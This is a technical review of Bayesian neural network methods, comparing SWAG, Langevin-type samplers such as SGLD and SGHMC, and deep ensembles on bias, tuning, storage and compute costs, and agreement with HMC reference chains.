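The number of columns K determines how many directions of joint movement the Gaussian can represent. Maddox and colleagues used 20 for images and 10 for language. In their test on a 56-layer image classifier, thirty draws from the Gaussian matched the SWA network's accuracy at K = 20 and at larger values up to 140. This is weak support for K = 20, because the test measured accuracy and sampling is meant to improve the predicted probabilities.

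A better argument for keeping some columns is the comparison with K = 0, which leaves only the diagonal part. Adding the 20 columns lowered NLL by 1% to 7% for the three networks trained on CIFAR-100, though it raised NLL by 4% for one of the three on CIFAR-10. The later studies use K = 100, but Sørensen and colleagues tuned only the learning rate for SWAG, so their results do not show that the extra 80 columns helped.

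The definition of the columns has also changed. In the 2019 algorithm, each column is the deviation from the running mean, whereas both later studies use the deviation from the mean of the last K iterates. The two definitions agree when the iterates fluctuate around a fixed point, but not when they drift along a valley in the loss. Suppose a weight drifts by one unit per epoch for 140 epochs, so that its standard deviation over the whole run is 41 units. With K = 20, the 2019 columns give a standard deviation of 67, because the running mean lags far behind the weight. The later definition gives 6, because it covers only the last 20 epochs. Once the diagonal part is averaged in, the weight's standard deviation across the sampled networks is 55 under the 2019 definition and 29 under the later one. Two implementations of "SWAG with K = 20" can therefore sample quite different distributions from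 the same run.

### How many networks to draw

Averaging M draws leaves each predicted probability with a random error of about s/√M, where s is the standard deviation of the probability across draws. This error raises the expected NLL by about s²/(2Mp²), where p is the average probability of the true label. For p = 0.5 and s = 0.3, the increase is 0.06 for 3 draws, 0.006 for 30 and 0.0009 for 200.

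The measurements fit this pattern of quickly diminishing returns. With a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and K = 20, Maddox and colleagues found that about 3 draws matched the NLL of the SWA network, and that about 30 were needed for stable accuracy. They recommend tuning M on validation data within the computing budget. Sørensen and colleagues also used 30 draws, and Onal and colleagues used 15. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, gains levelled off at 200 draws in total for ensembles of 20 fits. That is 10 draws per fit, which is consistent with the other results.

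The minimum number of draws for a prediction interval depends on its coverage. If the draws have the right spread, the outcome falls between the lowest and highest of M predictions with probability (M − 1)/(M + 1). This range is a 90% interval for 19 draws and a 95% interval for 39.

### The covariance scale

Maddox and colleagues tested several constants in front of the covariance sum Σ_diag + DDᵀ/(K − 1) for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100. Values below 1 worked better than 1, and 0.5 was best over several repetitions. The formula already includes this factor of ½, so the result supports the default and is not a reason to halve the covariance again.

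This makes reported scales easy to misread. Onal and colleagues give a scale of 1.0 next to a formula that already contains the ½. In the 2025 study, a scale of 1 likewise leaves the full formula, including the ½, unchanged. The researchers tested smaller scales on ensembles of SWAG fits for the two CIFAR data sets. Shrinking the covariance improved the log predictive density in every case except an ensemble of five on CIFAR-10. One explanation they mention is that averaging well-calibrated models can produce underconfident predictions. A scale tuned for a single fit may therefore be too large for an ensemble.

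### Refreshing the batch-normalisation statistics

A batch-normalisation layer subtracts a mean from each channel of its input and divides by a standard deviation. It computes both from the current batch during training, but uses stored averages from training for prediction. These averages fit the weights that produced them. A network drawn from the Gaussian has different weights, so its channels have different means and standard deviations, and the stored values distort the signal at every batch-normalisation layer.

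To fix this, one passes training data through each drawn network, without changing its weights, and stores new averages. Maddox and colleagues compared draws with and without this step on two independently trained Wide ResNets and found that it significantly improved NLL. For ImageNet they used a random 10% of the training data for each draw, as Sørensen and colleagues did for sleep recordings, so 30 draws take the equivalent of three passes through the training set. The SWA network also needs this step once.

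The 2025 study avoided the problem by replacing batch normalisation with filter response normalisation, which stores no averages. It also gave a Bayesian reason for the change. With batch normalisation, the prediction for one training example depends on the other examples in its batch, so the likelihood no longer splits into one factor per example. Language models normally use layer normalisation or a variant of it, which computes its statistics from each input separately and needs no refresh.

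### Storage, and why language models use adapters

SWAG stores K + 2 vectors the size of the weights: the mean, the second moment and the K columns of D. They can stay in ordinary memory outside the GPU. The table assumes 32-bit (4-byte) numbers.

| Model | Weights | One copy | K = 20 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank adapters for a 7-billion-weight language model | 4.5 million | 0.02 GB | 0.4 GB | 1.8 GB |
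| Image classifier (ResNet-50) | 25.6 million | 0.1 GB | 2.3 GB | 10 GB |
| Language model | 8 billion | 32 GB | 704 GB | 3,264 GB |

The storage is a minor inconvenience for the image classifier. For the language model, even K = 20 takes 22 times the model's memory, and every draw has to read all of D. Using several independent fits multiplies the storage by the number of fits.

Lower precision saves space, but rounding can wipe out a small variance because step 5 subtracts two nearly equal numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic this happens when a weight's standard deviation is below about 0.02% of its value, and in 16-bit arithmetic below about 2%. Fine-tuning often moves weights by less than that. Accumulating squared deviations from the running mean avoids the subtraction.

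Onal and colleagues reduced the number of weights instead. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a pretrained model, adds a product of two thin matrices to each selected weight matrix, and trains only the thin matrices. A rank-8 adapter for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. The researchers added adapters to the query and value matrices and the output layer of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, and fitted SWAG to the adapter weights alone.

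They fine-tuned the model on four sets of multiple-choice questions. On the hardest, a set of school science questions, SWA raised accuracy from 57.8% to 63.5% but worsened NLL from 1.14 to 1.87. Sampling networks with SWAG gave 62.3% accuracy and lowered NLL to 1.12. SWA worsened NLL on all four sets, and SWAG's NLL was always better than SWA's, but it beat ordinary fine-tuning on only three. On the fourth, a test of common sense, SWAG's NLL was 0.79, against 0.69 for ordinary fine-tuning. Sampling here mostly corrected overconfidence that the extra training had introduced.

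Adapters have the same kind of valley as the toy network. Multiplying one of an adapter's two thin matrices by a constant and dividing the other by it leaves their product unchanged. The diagonal part of the Gaussian adds independent noise to each matrix, which generally changes the product.

SWAG can also be applied to small parts of a network other than adapters. In *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, Li (2025) applied it only to the routers of a 3-billion-weight language model, arguing that a wrong routing choice in an early layer carries through all later ones. Each mixture-of-experts layer has a small router that sends every token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The router is a single matrix with one column per expert. With vectors of 2,048 numbers and 64 experts, for example, 32 routers would have 4.2 million weights, about as many as the adapters above. Whichever part one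 chooses, the frozen weights have zero variance, so the model average includes only the disagreement that varying the chosen part can produce.

### What the Gaussian captures and misses

The fitted Gaussian follows the shape of the loss along SGD's path. Maddox and colleagues found that the variance of the iterates matched the width of the loss in PreResNet-164, and the same match appeared with VGG-16 and on CIFAR-10. The match comes from the low-rank part of the covariance, because a purely diagonal covariance had almost no variance in the same directions. If one direction holds a tenth of the total variance of a million weights, a diagonal fit gives it only about a millionth of the total.

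A random direction lies almost entirely outside the span of D. In a network with a million weights and K = 20, on average only 20 millionths of the direction's squared length lie in the span. The diagonal part adds some variance outside the span, but no more than SGD's movement did, and that movement is far smaller than the width of the posterior in flat directions. The draws therefore vary too little in anything that depends on directions SGD did not explore.

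A Gaussian also cannot follow a curved set of solutions. If SGD visits (0.5, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) in the toy network, all three give the correct output of 1, but their mean gives 1.36. Maddox and colleagues expect the posterior of a deep network to be far from Gaussian even with unlimited data. They claim a Gaussian shape only within one basin, along the few directions in which the iterates move.

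One could skip the Gaussian and average the predictions of the collected networks. On VGG-16 this gave a lower NLL than SWAG (0.90 against SWAG's 0.95 on CIFAR-100), which is consistent with the way draws from the Gaussian strayed in the toy network. But SWAG did much better on the two larger networks (0.66 against 0.78 for PreResNet-164, and 0.61 against 0.77 for the Wide ResNet). So the Gaussian can help even though it distorts the distribution of the iterates, perhaps because its draws centre on the SWA network, which is better than any single iterate. Storing 30 collected networks also takes more space than storing the Gaussian with K = 20.

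### Signs that a fit has failed

The clearest published case of draws that are too similar comes from weather forecasting. In *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention*, Yadav, Adebiyi and Zhang (2026) fitted SWAG to ClimaX, a weather model with 108 million weights, and drew 19 forecasts for each date. Collecting the weights took 28.6 hours on one GPU. They ranked each real outcome among the 19 forecasts and measured how far the ranks were from evenly spread, where 0 is a perfect score. SWAG scored 0.2253. Nineteen identical forecasts that are too high half of the time and too low the other half would score exactly 0.225, so the draws were nearly identical.

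Stretching the 19 forecasts around their mean, by a factor fitted on validation data, improved the score to 0.068. SWAG may not account for all of the shortfall. Each network gives a single forecast with no allowance for noise in the outcome, so even forecasts from exact posterior samples could be too close together. When Maddox and colleagues ran SWAG on six small regression tasks, their networks also predicted the variance of the outcome, and the 95% intervals covered 90% to 97% of the outcomes.

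| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate too low or run too short | The draws agree with one another and with the SWA network, and averaging hardly changes NLL | Raise η, run longer, or raise the covariance scale |
| Learning rate too high | The training loss keeps climbing during the fixed-rate run | Lower η |
| Covariance scale too large | The SWA network does well, but single draws have a much higher training loss | Lower the scale |
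| Stale batch-normalisation statistics | Draws do badly with the stored statistics and well with fresh ones | Recompute them for every draw |
| Too few draws | The score changes with the random seed, and NLL keeps falling as M doubles | Draw more networks |
| Extra training overfits | The SWA network has a worse validation NLL than the starting network | Shorten the run or lower η |

It is normal for the training loss to rise at the start of the fixed-rate run, as the iterates spread out to their stationary distribution, and then level off. If the loss keeps rising instead, η is too high.

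Sampling can hide overfitting. The 2025 study trained small text classifiers without pretraining on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences. The SWA network had an NLL of 0.486, worse than the starting network's 0.412, while SWAG reached 0.401. The researchers suspect that the starting networks were already prone to overfitting and that the additional epochs made it worse. Comparing SWAG with the starting network alone would show only a small gain, so it is worth scoring the SWA network as well.

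## Langevin samplers: procedure, bias and cost

In SWAG, the spread of the networks comes from minibatch noise, which the practitioner controls only indirectly, through the learning rate and batch size. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds noise of known size and takes steps so small that the minibatch noise hardly matters. With small enough steps and a long enough run, its iterates are draws from the posterior, even if the gradient noise is uneven or absent in most directions. The compute SGLD needs depends on how small the steps must be.

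### The update

Brosse, Moulines and Durmus (2018), in *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, write SGLD for the whole negative log posterior, U(θ) = N·L(θ), with a step size γ. In terms of the learning rate η = γN for the average loss, one step is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ĝ(θₜ) + √(2η/N) zₜ

where zₜ holds d fresh standard normal numbers. Without the last term this is constant-rate SGD. For N = 50,000 and η = 0.1, the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.002 per weight and step.

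Without minibatch error and in the limit of very small steps, this noise makes the iterates follow the Langevin equation dθ = −∇U dt + √2 dW. The gradient moves probability downhill in weight space at a rate −p∇U, where p is the current density, and the noise spreads it from crowded regions to empty ones at a rate −∇p. When p is the posterior, which is proportional to exp(−U), ∇p equals −p∇U and the two flows cancel at every point, so the posterior stays unchanged whether or not the loss is quadratic.

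At each step, minibatch error contributes noise with covariance (η²/B)C, and the sampler adds noise with variance 2η/N in every direction. Halving η quarters the minibatch noise covariance but only halves the added noise variance, so the minibatch noise becomes negligible by comparison as η approaches zero. Welling and Teh's original method therefore lowers the step size towards zero, which makes the run slow. Brosse and colleagues cite a result that the error of such a run after n steps shrinks at best like n^(−1/3), compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary Monte Carlo. Reducing the error tenfold then takes at least a thousand times as many steps, instead of a hundred. Most users keep the step size fixed and accept some bias.

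### The bias at a fixed step size

The spread equation for SGD needs only one more term, the covariance of the added noise per step divided by η:

ΣH + HΣ = (η/B) C + (2/N) I

If H and C share the same axes, H and Σ commute, and multiplying by N/2 gives

NHΣ = I + (ηN/2B) C

For exact posterior samples the right-hand side would be the identity matrix I, so the second term is the bias. Along a direction with gradient variance c, the bias equals ηNc/(2B), which is the temperature T at which plain SGD samples that direction. SGLD therefore samples at temperature 1 + T. The noise it adds makes almost no difference where T is large, but when T is close to zero, SGD hardly moves and SGLD has nearly the right spread.

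For finite step sizes, the ratio of SGLD's variance to the posterior variance is (2 + ηNc/B)/(2 − ηh), where h is the curvature. This reduces to 1 + T when ηh is small. *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (Paulin and Whalley, 2026) gives the same expression for a Gaussian target. The covariance that Brosse and colleagues derive for strongly convex losses, whose curvature is everywhere at least some fixed positive amount, also agrees to leading order.

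Mandt and colleagues published an equation of this form in 2017, but its step size does not match the one in their update. The update multiplies the gradient by εN/2, so η is εN/2 and the bias term should be (εN²/4B)C. They print (εN/2B)C, which is correct only if ε means η there. Using the update's ε in the printed term understates the bias by a factor of N/2, or 25,000 for a training set of 50,000.

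The two-weight example, with one steep and one flat direction, illustrates the formula. The last column gives the time a deviation along the flat weight takes to shrink to about a third of its initial size.

| Method and learning rate | Temperature, steep and flat | KL divergence | Epochs to forget the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, 0.1 | 25 and 0.25 | 10.7 | 2 |
| SGLD, 0.1 | 26 and 1.25 | 10.9 | 2 |
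| SGD, 0.004 | 1 and 0.01 | 1.81 | 50 |
| SGLD, 0.004 | 2 and 1.01 | 0.15 | 50 |
| SGLD, 0.0004 | 1.1 and 1.001 | 0.002 | 500 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, SGLD behaves like SGD along the steep weight and comes close to the posterior along the flat one. At 0.004, minibatch noise alone gives the steep weight the right variance, and SGLD's added noise doubles it. SGLD still matches the posterior much better overall than SGD does, because SGD has almost no spread along the flat weight at that rate.

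### The price of a smaller bias

The last two rows of the table follow a general rule. A deviation in the flattest direction, with curvature h_min, takes 1/(ηh_min) steps to shrink to a third. If T is the excess temperature one is willing to accept in the noisiest direction, where the gradient variance is c_max, then η is 2BT/(Nc_max). Substituting this and converting steps to epochs gives

epochs to forget the start = c_max / (2T·h_min)

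When C equals H, this is κ/(2T) epochs, where κ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. For κ = 100, an excess T of 1 takes 50 epochs and an excess of 0.1 takes 500. The batch size and the number of examples cancel out. A larger batch permits a larger step, but each epoch has fewer steps.

A preconditioner that equalizes the curvatures removes κ and leaves an excess of 1/(2T), so reaching an excess of 0.1 takes five epochs. The preconditioned SGLD runs of Negrea and colleagues needed a comparable two to three epochs per independent sample on small regression models.

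Deep networks have a far larger κ, because weight decay supplies the only curvature in directions that the data don't determine. SGLD eventually spreads as widely in those directions as the prior allows, but the time scale for CIFAR-10 is 200 epochs at η = 0.1, as estimated earlier, and 5,000 epochs at η = 0.004. An SGLD run of ordinary length therefore still depends on its starting point in most directions, even though its update is correct.

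### Rare large gradients

The variance formula describes only part of the error. Paulin and Whalley bound the Wasserstein distance between SGLD's stationary distribution and the posterior, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance between paired draws from the two distributions, over all ways of pairing them. For strongly convex losses, they prove that this distance shrinks at least in proportion to the step size if the fourth moment of the gradient error is finite. If only the variance is finite, they prove only that it shrinks at least in proportion to the square root of the step size.

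They show with a one-weight example that the weaker guarantee sometimes gives the true rate. The gradient error is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise ±σ/√p, so its variance is σ² for every p, and the variance of the iterates does not depend on p either. But for tiny p, the chain usually behaves as if it had no gradient noise, and occasionally a spike throws it far away. In their numerical calculation for p = 10⁻⁸ and σ = 2, the distance at first falls as the square root of the step size, and becomes proportional to the step size only at much smaller steps.

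For a single weight with c = h, their bounds imply that reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε passes through the data when the noise has light tails, and about 1/ε² when only its variance is bounded, ignoring constants and logarithms. At an error of 0.1, that is 10 passes in the first case and 100 in the second. The samplers with random acceptance steps in the lower-bound proofs need only about 1/ε passes even in the second case.

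### Why more data makes the bias worse

Users commonly choose γ proportional to 1/N, which keeps η fixed as the training set grows. Brosse and colleagues prove that, with this choice and a strongly convex loss, SGLD's stationary distribution does not approach the posterior as N grows. The posterior narrows like 1/√N, but the spread due to minibatch noise depends only on η and B. In the two-weight example, raising N from 50,000 to 5 million at η = 0.1 raises the steep weight's temperature from 26 to 2,501 and the flat weight's from 1.25 to 26. The distance between SGLD and plain SGD shrinks like 1/√N.

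Brosse and colleagues checked this on a logistic regression with two weights and between 100 and 100,000 simulated examples. With full gradients, the mean of the Langevin samples approached the optimum at a rate of 1/N. With minibatches, the means of the SGLD samples and the SGD iterates each stayed at a constant distance from it. On a public data set of forest cover types, SGLD and SGD gave nearly the same test NLL for large N.

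Smaller steps and larger batches both correct the bias, and they require the same growth in computation. If γ shrinks like N^(−β) and the batch grows like N^α, then α + β must equal 2, and the computation grows in proportion to N however the two are split. Brosse and colleagues instead recommend reducing the gradient noise itself. Their variant, SGLDFP, first finds the optimum θ*, then subtracts each example's gradient at θ* from its current gradient. The differences are small near θ*, so the noise nearly vanishes there. On the forest data, the variance of SGLDFP grew like N instead of N², and its test NLL was better than that of SGLD.

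The trick requires the chain to stay close to a single reference point θ*, as it does in a regression model. In a deep network, a correct sampler spreads out over hundreds of thousands of flat directions, so the gradients at θ* poorly approximate the gradients elsewhere.

### Momentum, preconditioning and adaptive steps

Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) gives the weights a velocity r. In its simplest form, with step size s and friction f, the update that Schlager, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Posterior Exploration with Optimizer-Derived Geometry*, use is

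θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + s rₜ

rₜ₊₁ = rₜ − s N ĝ(θₜ) − s f rₜ + √(2s(f − e)) zₜ

Friction removes energy from the motion and noise restores it. The number e is an estimate of how much of that noise the minibatch gradients already supply, so the method adds only the rest. The correction can remove the bias as long as e is smaller than f.

Momentum does not remove the trade-off if e is zero. In the quadratic case with strong friction, the excess temperature is sN²c/(2Bf), and a deviation with curvature h takes f/(sNh) steps to shrink to about a third. Keeping the excess temperature at or below T therefore takes c_max/(2T·h_min) epochs, the same as for SGLD. Momentum still helps when step size, rather than gradient noise, limits the sampler.

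Schlager and colleagues precondition SGHMC with information that training has already produced. The AdamW optimiser keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. Their method turns one of these averages, or the last gradient, into a scale for each layer, keeps the scales fixed, and starts sampling from the trained weights. On CIFAR-10, with a network of 428,000 weights and eight chains, the NLL was 0.305 for a deep ensemble, 0.264 for plain SGHMC, and 0.258 for SGHMC scaled by the last gradient. An SGHMC variant that learns its own scales during warm-up reached only 0.294.

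The larger benefit of preconditioning was that it worked over a wider range of step sizes, whereas plain SGHMC got much worse when the step size was wrong. Using a separate scale for every weight, however, led to numerical failures on several data sets. Schlager and colleagues report each method at its best of three step sizes and describe no validation split for the image data, so the gains over the ensemble may be slightly overstated.

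A step scale that changes during sampling introduces another bias. Preconditioned SGLD (pSGLD) divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, as RMSProp does. When step size depends on position, the chain spends more time where its steps are small. In one dimension, its stationary density is proportional to the posterior divided by the local step size. Removing this bias requires a correction term that takes a lot of computation. Rajpal, Leimkuhler and Jiang (2025) explain the bias in *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks*, but they print the inverse of the factor that follows from their equation.

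Adaptive SGLD uses one step size for all weights. The step size shrinks when a running average of the squared gradient norm is high and grows when it is low, within fixed limits. Weighting each sample by its step size corrects for the extra time the sampler spends where steps are small. The MNIST test used a three-layer network and ran for 200 epochs, with the first 100 discarded. With a Gaussian prior, ordinary SGLD had an NLL of 0.192 and the adaptive version 0.193. With a horseshoe prior, which favours many weights near zero and a few large ones, the NLLs were 0.086 and 0.080 respectively. The adaptive method remained stable at step sizes where SGLD did not, but changing the prior improved the NLL far more than changing the sampler.

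Cyclical schedules start with a large step size, lower it along a cosine curve, then jump back up and repeat. Rajpal and colleagues describe the sampler as searching for new modes while the steps are large and refining its position in one of them while they are small. The small-step part of each cycle has little bias, but to reach equilibrium along the flat directions it would have to last as long as the κ/(2T) rule requires.

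### Minibatch splitting and microcanonical samplers

In *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*, Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2024) divide the training set into fixed batches, pass through them in order, and then pass through them again in reverse. At any given setting of the weights, the gradient errors of all batches in one sweep add up to zero. With independently drawn batches, the errors accumulate like a random walk, which causes the excess temperature. The argument for at most one independent sample per pass does not cover methods like this one, which exploit the finite size of the training set.

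Microcanonical samplers move the particle at constant speed. The gradient changes only its direction, and a small random disturbance keeps it from retracing its path. The dynamics are designed so that the particle's positions still follow the posterior. A very large gradient therefore cannot cause a large jump in weight space, which makes the method attractive for networks whose curvature varies a lot.

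The recent studies that use these methods mostly start the sampling chains from trained networks. Ordinary training from separate random starts produces several solutions, and one chain then explores the neighbourhood of each, so the chains don't have to find good weights or cross between basins. Their coverage of the posterior depends on the number of solutions and on how far each chain moves from its starting point.

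### The case that sampling now costs about as much as training

Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that this two-stage approach answers the old objection that sampling takes too long. Citing results from recent papers, they write that sampling from a good starting point takes each chain roughly as long as the training before it, whereas older methods and software took 10 to 100 times as long. The table gives log predictive densities converted to NLL.

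| Network and task | Weights sampled | Score | Baseline | Sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | NLL | 0.30 (deep ensemble) | 0.26 (microcanonical) |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | NLL | 0.99 (deep ensemble) | 0.77 (microcanonical) |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | NLL | 0.56 (SWA) | 0.31 (minibatch splitting) |
| The same | 73 million | Calibration error | 0.014 (SWA) | 0.005 (minibatch splitting) |
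| Llama 3 language model | 218 million of 8 billion | Detection of unfamiliar text (1 is perfect) | 0.80 (SGD) | 0.95 (SGHMC) |
| The same | 218 million of 8 billion | Loss on English text | 4.20 (SGD) | 4.40 (SGHMC) |

Sommer and Rügamer develop microcanonical samplers, and the first two rows come from their own group. The baselines also differ from row to row. The 0.31 comes from averaging over many networks, while the 0.56 comes from SWA, which is a single network and often overconfident. SWAG would be the natural competitor, since it starts from the same kind of run and does average predictions, but it is not in the table. The deep ensemble on CIFAR-10 reached only 90% accuracy, well below what a ResNet-18 achieves with the usual random crops and flips of the training images. In the last row the sampler is worse than plain SGD. The table does show that samplers run on networks with tens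 of millions of weights and give sensible predictions.

In another comparison, on a small regression task predicting aircraft wing noise, a deep ensemble needed 35 members to match the log predictive density of a single chain with 1,000 samples, and took longer. The network had three hidden layers of 16 units, so training and storing it took very little compute and memory. The result could be different for a large network.

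Run times from Schlager and colleagues independently illustrate what "as long as training" means. For a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST (60,000 pictures of clothing), training the starting points for four parallel chains took 1 to 1.5 hours. Sampling took up to one hour in the longest setting, which had 50,000 warm-up steps and 100,000 sampling steps, or about 640 epochs at a batch size of 256. A more typical setting has 5,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps, or 64 epochs. Reusing the optimiser statistics makes the warm-up, a third of those steps, unnecessary.

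The parity in compute also holds per chain. Ten chains from ten starting points require ten training runs before sampling begins, which already takes as much compute as training a ten-member deep ensemble.

Sommer and Rügamer also argue that the bias from finite steps matters less than starting in a poor place or collecting too few samples. Accept-reject tests would remove the bias, but they reject nearly every proposal in high dimensions. Sommer and Rügamer's argument is plausible, but they make it conditional on a small enough step size, and the κ/(2T) rule gives the computation this requires. A short chain with small steps has little of this bias because it has hardly moved. Sommer and Rügamer concede that nobody can guarantee convergence for such networks on a realistic budget.

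### Tuning trouble

They acknowledge that all SG-MCMC methods are highly sensitive to the batch size, step size and noise level, and that methods that adapt these settings help only partly.

SGLD's results in a study by a different group illustrate this. In *VIKING*, Fadel, Roy and colleagues (2025) propose a variational method and compare it with SGLD and other methods. They tuned SGLD by grid search with a budget similar to their own method's, discarded the first 50 epochs, and collected one network every 50 epochs up to epoch 300. The networks had 44,426 weights for Fashion-MNIST and 272,378 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10.

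| Method | Fashion-MNIST, accuracy and NLL | SVHN, accuracy and NLL | CIFAR-10, accuracy and NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trained network (MAP) | 88.3%, 0.41 | 94.7%, 0.20 | 82.4%, 0.54 |
| SGLD | 89.9%, 0.32 | 69.8%, 1.94 | 49.5%, 2.41 |
| SWAG | 89.8%, 0.33 | 94.7%, 0.22 | 86.5%, 0.45 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 91.0%, 0.67 | 96.5%, 0.23 | 91.9%, 0.49 |

On Fashion-MNIST, SGLD had the best NLL of the eight methods in the study. On CIFAR-10, its NLL was worse than the 2.30 obtained by giving each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1, while SWAG had no such collapse. Fadel and colleagues suspect that SGLD needed many more steps or better tuning. Both are likely, since 300 epochs produced only five samples. The result is a much better guide to what a practitioner with a grid search and a moderate budget may get from SGLD on CIFAR-10 than to what an expert could get.

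The calibration figures in the same study warrant caution. The study reports an ECE of 0.69 for SWAG on CIFAR-10, with an accuracy of 86.5% and a mean confidence of 91.4%. Overconfident bins can contribute at most the error rate, 0.135, and underconfident bins at most one minus the mean confidence, 0.086, so the ECE of such a classifier cannot exceed their sum, about 0.22.

### Costs side by side

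In the table, a "run" is one ordinary training run of the network. The figures for SWA and SWAG follow the published settings.

| Method | Training | Networks stored | Passes per prediction | Settings to tune | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWA | 1 run, plus 0.1 to 1 run at a fixed rate | 1 | 1 | Fixed rate, length of that phase | Running mean, one refresh of batch-normalisation statistics |
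| SWAG | As for SWA, plus the search for the rate | K + 2, so 22 to 102 | About 30 | As for SWA, plus collection interval, K, covariance scale | Store deviations, draw networks, refresh statistics for each draw |
| SGLD | Hundreds of epochs for a few samples, more if the curvature is very uneven | 1 per sample | 1 per sample | Step size or schedule, discarded epochs, spacing of samples, prior | One line of noise in the update, no batch normalisation |
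| Newer samplers from trained networks | 1 run per chain, plus about as long again | 1 per sample, often hundreds | Up to about 1,000 | Step size, batch size, friction or preconditioner, warm-up, number of chains, spacing | A sampling library, no batch normalisation |
| Deep ensemble | 1 run per member | 1 per member, often 5 to 10 | 1 per member | Number of members | None |

Deep ensembles need no code change and SGLD needs the shortest of the other methods, but SGLD is much easier to get wrong. Ensemble members are ordinary networks trained in the usual way. With SGLD, too large a step turns the sampler into SGD in the noisy directions, and too small a step leaves the samples close to the start. Either failure can go unnoticed because accuracy may still be reasonable. The checks for a failed SWAG fit also apply to SGLD, and the most important is whether the draws disagree with one another.

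SWAG has the greatest advantage over the samplers when training takes a lot of compute and a trained network already exists. Its extra phase may then take a tenth of a training run, although a search over 21 learning rates can cancel the saving. The samplers become more competitive when several trained networks are available, for instance from an existing ensemble.

Storage rarely limits the use of Langevin samplers on mid-sized networks. For the image classifier with 25.6 million weights, 1,000 samples take about 100 GB, compared with 2.3 GB for SWAG with K = 20. Sommer and Rügamer advise writing all samples to disk, since disk space is cheap, and compressing them afterwards instead of keeping only every hundredth sample from the start. For a language model with 8 billion weights, 1,000 samples would take 32 TB, so studies at that scale sample only some of the weights.

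Prediction takes most of the compute for a model in regular use. Sommer and Rügamer call it the main practical bottleneck, because a sampled model can need up to 1,000 times as much compute per prediction as a single network. They hope future research will find a way to distil the samples into a small set that predicts equally well. Much of this compute is already avoidable if one needs only the average predicted probability. By the earlier estimate of the random error, using 30 independent draws raises the expected NLL by only about 0.006 in a case where the networks disagree considerably. Thirty well-spaced samples then do nearly as well as a thousand, with the same compute per prediction as SWAG. Estimates of rare events need more samples.

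## Whether a closer match to the posterior predicts better

Langevin samplers take more computation than SWAG and, with small steps and a long run, come closer to the posterior. For someone who only wants good predictions, the extra computation is worthwhile only if a closer match improves them. If the labels came from a network whose weights were drawn from the prior, no method could beat exact BMA in expected NLL. But people choose Gaussian priors mostly for convenience, and the labels of real photographs don't come from a neural network, so we need experiments to find out whether a closer match helps.

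### Comparing predictions with HMC

Comparing two distributions over millions of weights is impractical, and would be of little use because many settings of the weights give the same function. Researchers instead run HMC as a reference and compare its averaged predictions with those of another method. Agreement is the share of test inputs on which both methods give the highest probability to the same label. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, averaged over the test inputs. It ranges from 0, for identical predictions, to 1.

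A method can predict the same label as HMC when the total variation between them is large, and a different label when it is small. If HMC gives three classes the probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 and another method gives 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, the labels agree but the total variation is 0.20. If HMC gives 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 and the other method gives 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15, the labels differ but the total variation is only 0.05.

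The table shows how Izmailov and colleagues scored less compute-intensive methods against their three HMC chains, using a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Mean-field variational inference fits an independent Gaussian to each weight. The HMC row compares one chain with the average of the other two, so it shows how closely HMC reproduces its own result. The corrupted images are CIFAR-10 test photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts.

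| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 90% | 94% | 0.074 | 71% |
| SGLD | 89% | 92% | 0.110 | 79% |
| Deep ensemble | 88% | 92% | 0.115 | 77% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86% | 89% | 0.136 | 75% |
| One network trained with SGD | 83% | 85% | 0.190 | 71% |

On ordinary test images, the methods closer to HMC are also more accurate. This is partly automatic, because a method that is six points less accurate than HMC must predict a different label on at least 6% of the images. The deep ensemble comes about as close to HMC as SGLD does, although it wasn't designed to sample the posterior. On corrupted images, the methods closer to HMC are no longer more accurate. HMC does no better than a single network, while SGLD and the deep ensemble are six to eight points more accurate than HMC.

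All of these networks trained without data augmentation (the random crops and flips that usually enlarge an image training set), which is one reason a single network reached only 83%. Averaging might help less with a stronger baseline.

### Doubts about the reference

These comparisons assume that the HMC chains represent the posterior. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed the released samples with a stricter measure, the share of images on which all three chains give the same label. Whenever the three disagree, at least one chain also disagrees with the average of the other two, so an average of 94% on the original measure could mean anything from 82% to 94% on the stricter one. Even at 94%, the uncertainty in the reference is similar in size to the gaps between the better methods in the table.

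Lucius Bushnaq objects on different grounds in a forum post, *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*. Because the chains differed widely in some individual weights, he suspects that they jump between basins too quickly and so spend too much time in small ones, which generalise poorly. But fast jumping alone would not cause this bias. HMC's accept-reject step keeps the posterior unchanged, so a chain that moved freely between basins would spend the right share of its time in each. The danger is that chains move too rarely, and three chains could all miss the same large region and still agree in their predictions.

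Bushnaq also describes the HMC networks as generalising worse than the SGD networks, which is true only on shifted data. On ordinary test images, the HMC networks were clearly better.

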